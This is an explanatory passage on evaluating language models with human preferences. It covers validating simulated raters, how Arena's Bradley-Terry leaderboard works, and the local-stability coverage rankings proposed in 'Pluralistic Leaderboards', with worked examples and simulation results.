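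Testers have to report the prediction error separately for each group and for disputed responses, since an overall average can hide large errors in either. They should then compute the benchmark's final score twice with the same welfare function, once from real ratings and once from predicted ones, and compare the results. Predictions accurate enough to estimate a mean may vary too little to estimate a minimum. The size of the real sample also limits how precise this check can be. If 20% of jurors object, estimating that share with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 400 people.

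The people recruited for these checks can also improve the estimate. Bang and colleagues combine their answers with the model's prediction, counting a model worth *r* respondents as *r* extra people. If 30% of 20 real jurors object and a model worth 23 people predicts 20%, the combined estimate is (20 × 0.30 + 23 × 0.20)/43 = 24.7%, which is as accurate on average as asking 43 people. Real results also improve the model's predictions. For subgroups, the best model was worth 27 people when given only the question and 163 when also given the whole population's real answers.

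These gains are averages over many questions, and the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. On surveys of populations with less presence online, such as Afrobarometer, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 people. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping full human samples for those populations and for any single question where the stakes are high. They also scored each question separately, so their results don't show whether a simulated person gives a realistic combination of answers. A benchmark that averages each juror's ratings before applying a welfare function depends on those combinations, so its designers need to check them against data in which the same people answered many questions.

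## Can one leaderboard serve users who want different things?

Arena, a website called LMArena until January 2026, ranks models by votes that anyone can cast. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024. Arena has since collected more than 5 million.

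The main leaderboard ranks every model in a single list. If 60% of voters want one kind of model and 40% want another, the models near the top may all be ones the 40% don't like.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Each language model *i* has a score θᵢ, and the chance that its answer beats model *j*'s is

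P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. A program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, for example to test a new model quickly, so it gives less weight to each vote on those pairs.

Arena then converts the scores to a scale like the one for chess ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,124 points and ChatGPT-4o has 1,078 in an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which uses votes released in July 2025. On the usual chess scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, that lead gives Gemini a 57% chance of winning a vote.

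Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes later corrections, including one for a bias towards the answer on the left in some battles. These keep the central assumption that each model has one quality score, whoever is voting. That assumption can be tested against votes. Under it, if *a* beats *b* 60% of the time and *b* beats *c* 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so *a* must beat *c* about 69% of the time.

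Arena publishes each model's rank with a rank spread, the range of ranks consistent with the models' confidence intervals. More votes narrow the spread, but they don't show whether a 60–40 result comes from people who are all mildly unsure or from two groups that firmly disagree.

### Two populations with the same votes

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In the first population, 60% of users rank them *abcdef*, from best to worst, and 40% rank them *fedcba*. The second population has ten groups of equal size, with these rankings:

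*abcfde*, *cbdfea*, *cdafbe*, *aebfdc*, *bedfac*, *adefcb*, *adefbc*, *bcefad*, *bcefda*, *acdfeb*

In both populations, the model with the earlier letter wins every pair by 60% to 40%. The Bradley-Terry ranking is therefore *abcdef* for both. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking always matches the Borda count, which depends only on how often each model wins.

Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the first population, 40% of users get the three models they like least, and the leaderboard ranks their favourite last. In the second, everyone finds their favourite, which is *a* for 50% of users, *b* for 30% and *c* for 20%.

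The scores also fit these votes badly. The fitted model predicts that *a* will beat *b* about 53% of the time and *f* about 66% of the time, but *a* actually beats each of them 60% of the time.

Two votes from each person would be enough to distinguish the two populations, but one vote from each would not, however many people voted. In the first population, everyone who prefers *f* to *a* also prefers *e* to *b*, while in the second, none of them do. The Bradley-Terry calculation loses this information because it does not use the identity of the voter.

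### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a test from research on electing committees. The top *k* models are *locally stable* if, for every model outside the top *k*, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to every model in the top *k*. The idea is that a group larger than 1/*k* of the users has a claim to one of the *k* places.

The *stability ratio* is *k* times the largest share of users who prefer some missing model to the whole top *k*. A ratio above 1 is a violation. For the first population and the ranking *abcdef*, the missing model is always *f*:

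| Top *k* | Users who prefer *f* to all of them | Allowed share (1/*k*) | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 40% | 100% | 0.4 |
| *a*, *b* | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 40% | 33% | 1.2 |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | 40% | 20% | 2.0 |

Replacing *c* with *f* in the top three repairs the violation. The 60% still have *a* and the 40% now have *f*, so nobody prefers a model left out of the top three, and the ratio is 0.

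The same top three would also pass in the second population, where 20% of users prefer *c* to *a*, *b* and *f*, a ratio of 0.6. So *a*, *b* and *f* would be a safe choice even if we didn't know which of the two populations we had. But in the second population, a fifth of users would lose their favourite model to one that everyone ranks fourth.

Sometimes no choice is stable. Suppose half of the users rank models *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* above all others, split evenly between the orders *abcd*, *bcda*, *cdab* and *dabc*. The other half rank *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* highest, with the same pattern of orders. Any top three includes at most one of the four favourites of one half, say *a*. Three quarters of that half prefer *d* to *a*. They make up 37.5% of all users, which is more than the third allowed. A general method can therefore guarantee only approximate stability.

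### How the method works

Earlier algorithms for this problem needed every voter's full ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues adapted one to work with a limited number of pairwise votes from each user. To choose a top *k*, it goes through these steps:

1. Find a lottery over sets of about *k*/2 models, such that for any other model, few users would prefer it to every model in a randomly drawn set.
2. From the sets in the lottery, pick the one that leaves the fewest users poorly served. A user is poorly served if the set's best model, in their view, matches or beats the best model in a random draw less than about a quarter of the time.
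3. Set aside the users who are well served and repeat the process for the rest, with a set about half as large each time.
4. Combine the sets.

For a top eight, the sets would have about four, two, one and one models.

Each round leaves at most about a quarter of the remaining users poorly served, so the number of remaining users falls faster than the size of the sets. Some users counted as well served may still prefer a missing model, but for any one missing model they make up at most 8/*k* of all users in the first round, 4/*k* in the second, 2/*k* in the third and so on, which adds up to 16/*k*. The guaranteed stability ratio is therefore about 16, plus an allowance for sampling error.

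That guarantee is too weak to help with a short list. It limits the share of users who prefer a model missing from the list to 16/*k*, which is 320% for a top five. The limit falls below 100% only when *k* is at least 17.

The researchers propose two ways to extend the method from a set to a ranking. The *checkpoint method* finds good sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them in that order, leaving out repeats. This doubling raises the guaranteed ratio to about 64, so the guarantee is uninformative for a leaderboard of 20 models. The other method adds one model at a time, choosing each for the users whom the list so far serves poorly. It has no strong guarantee, and the evidence for it is experimental.

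The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to *k*. In a sample run of the checkpoint method with 20 models, the median user made 24 comparisons and the busiest made 95. Adding one model at a time reduced the median to 5 and the maximum to 45, but required 74,150 simulated users instead of 39,080. Arena users had cast an average of fewer than three votes each by January 2024.

### Tests on simulated Arena users

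Haghtalab and colleagues built a simulated population from about 140,000 votes released by LMArena. They kept the 20 highest-ranked models and calculated a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a ranking that was a random variation on that category's ranking. The probability of a user having a particular ranking was multiplied by a setting, φ, for each pair of models it ordered differently from the category's ranking. At φ = 0.1 most users stay close to their category's ranking, and at 0.9 they vary widely.

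The Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five at φ = 0.1, and for the top five at φ = 0.5. At φ = 0.9 it had no violations, because no large group agreed on a missing model. The two new methods had none at any setting, so they did far better than their guarantees. These are the top six from one run at φ = 0.1:

| Place | Bradley-Terry | Checkpoint method | One model at a time |
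|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview |
| 3 | Grok 3 preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | ChatGPT-4o |
| 4 | o3 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| 5 | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Maverick | Grok 4 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview |

The published category rankings explain the violation. Gemini's March preview came first in two categories that together contain 30% of the simulated users. At φ = 0.1, about 90% of users keep their category's favourite in first place, so about 27% of all users prefer the preview to every other model. That is more than the 25% allowed for a top four and the 20% allowed for a top five. The violation ends at the top six, which includes the preview.

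But the preview is an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model already in first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in the larger of the two categories, which has 17% of users, so many of the users who count as unrepresented would find their second choice at the top of the list. Local stability uses only the order of each person's preferences, so it treats these users exactly like the 40% in the earlier example who disliked all of the top three.

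The violation occurred in a ranking based on simulated users. When LMArena fitted the Bradley-Terry model directly to the same released votes, the March preview came second, and a top four that includes it would not have this problem. The experiment shows that a Bradley-Terry ranking can fail the test in a realistic setting, but not that Arena's published leaderboard failed it.

### What the simulation assumes

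Each simulated user has one fixed ranking and always votes according to it. A real person might prefer one model for fixing code and another for writing a wedding speech, and might vote differently on two answers from the same model. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest counting the task as part of a user's type, so that each person's preferences only have to be fixed within a task. But the method would then need many votes from the same person on the same kind of task.

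The method also has to choose which models to show each person, based on that person's earlier votes and on everyone else's. Arena already favours pairs that will reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't tailor them to the voter. It collected its millions of existing votes without this tailoring, and Haghtalab and colleagues leave open how to achieve fair representation with existing data.

The simulation also assumes that people divide by type of prompt. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) casts doubt on this using the same votes. Votes agreed much more when grouped by language, but task-specific rankings predicted the votes on their own tasks hardly better than the global ranking did. A simulation that grouped people by language might give different results.

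Other studies have found that model rankings differ between demographic groups. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Some of this variation is due to chance, since each group casts only part of the votes.

Individual rankings are harder to interpret because their agreement with the overall ranking depends on the scoring method. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 people who had voted on Arena at least 25 times. The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, which would mean that the leaderboard is almost useless for predicting a typical user's preferences. The average was 0.43 with Elo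 ratings, which change a little after each vote.

Both figures come from the same votes, so the low one can't be a simple measure of how much people disagree. The average person entered 59 prompts, or about six battles per model. With so few battles, a model can easily win all of them, and the Bradley-Terry formula then has no finite best score for it. Even people with identical tastes would get different rankings from so little data. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

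### A separate ranking for each prompt

Another approach is to publish several rankings. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method from 2025, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but lets each model's score depend on the prompt. A model could then rank first for a geometry problem and tenth for a poem. Haghtalab and colleagues contrast this with their own goal, a single ranking that represents every large group, including groups nobody has identified.

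Arena already uses the idea in simpler forms. It has leaderboards for eight occupational fields and for expert-level prompts. Its router, Max, sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. An early version of Max came first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1,500, which is good evidence that choosing a model for each prompt is useful.

Narrower rankings are based on fewer votes. Arena (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. Since 5.5% of prompts count as expert-level, a model would need about 18,000 votes overall to collect 1,000 on those prompts.

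Ranking by prompt also can't help when people prefer different answers to the same prompt. If everyone in the first population asked the same question, *f* would still come last, and a router would send all of them to *a*. Serving the 40% requires information about the person, such as their past votes or a stated preference. The interface in *Who Defines "Best"?* lets readers choose how much each type of prompt counts and see how the ranking changes, which helps people who know what they will use a model for.

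### What does third place mean?

A Bradley-Terry leaderboard ranks models by their estimated chance of winning a vote. A leaderboard built for coverage can place *f* third, even though *f* loses to every other model by 60% to 40%, because *f* serves people whom the first two models don't.

Local stability barely constrains the rest of the order. In the first population, the ranking *afedcb* is stable at every cutoff, because everyone's favourite is on the list once it includes *a* and *f*. This ranking puts *b* last, although *b* beats every model except *a*. The test doesn't determine first place either, since any single model passes when *k* = 1, so *f* could come first even though 60% of users prefer *a*.

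The test also doesn't give larger groups more places. A group that makes up 40% of users and agrees on a favourite has a claim to only one place in the top five, the same as a group of 21%. Haghtalab and colleagues mention stricter, proportional rules as future work, but they prove that nobody could reliably check whether a top *k* satisfies one such rule, even if users ranked *k* models at a time.

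A coverage ranking therefore suits people who will try several models before choosing one. Someone who will use only the first model on the list gains nothing from *f* being third, and a company that must pick one model for all its staff needs to know how well each model satisfies everyone, which a welfare function measures. A coverage ranking would also change developers' incentives, because a model would move up by becoming the favourite of a neglected group, while a good all-round model that is nobody's favourite could fall.

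A leaderboard could publish the Bradley-Terry scores beside a coverage shortlist and state what share of users would choose each shortlisted model. In the first population, a shortlist of *a*, *b* and *f* would have shares of 60%, 0% and 40%. Readers could then see that a large minority would choose *f* and that no one would lose their favourite if *b* were removed.
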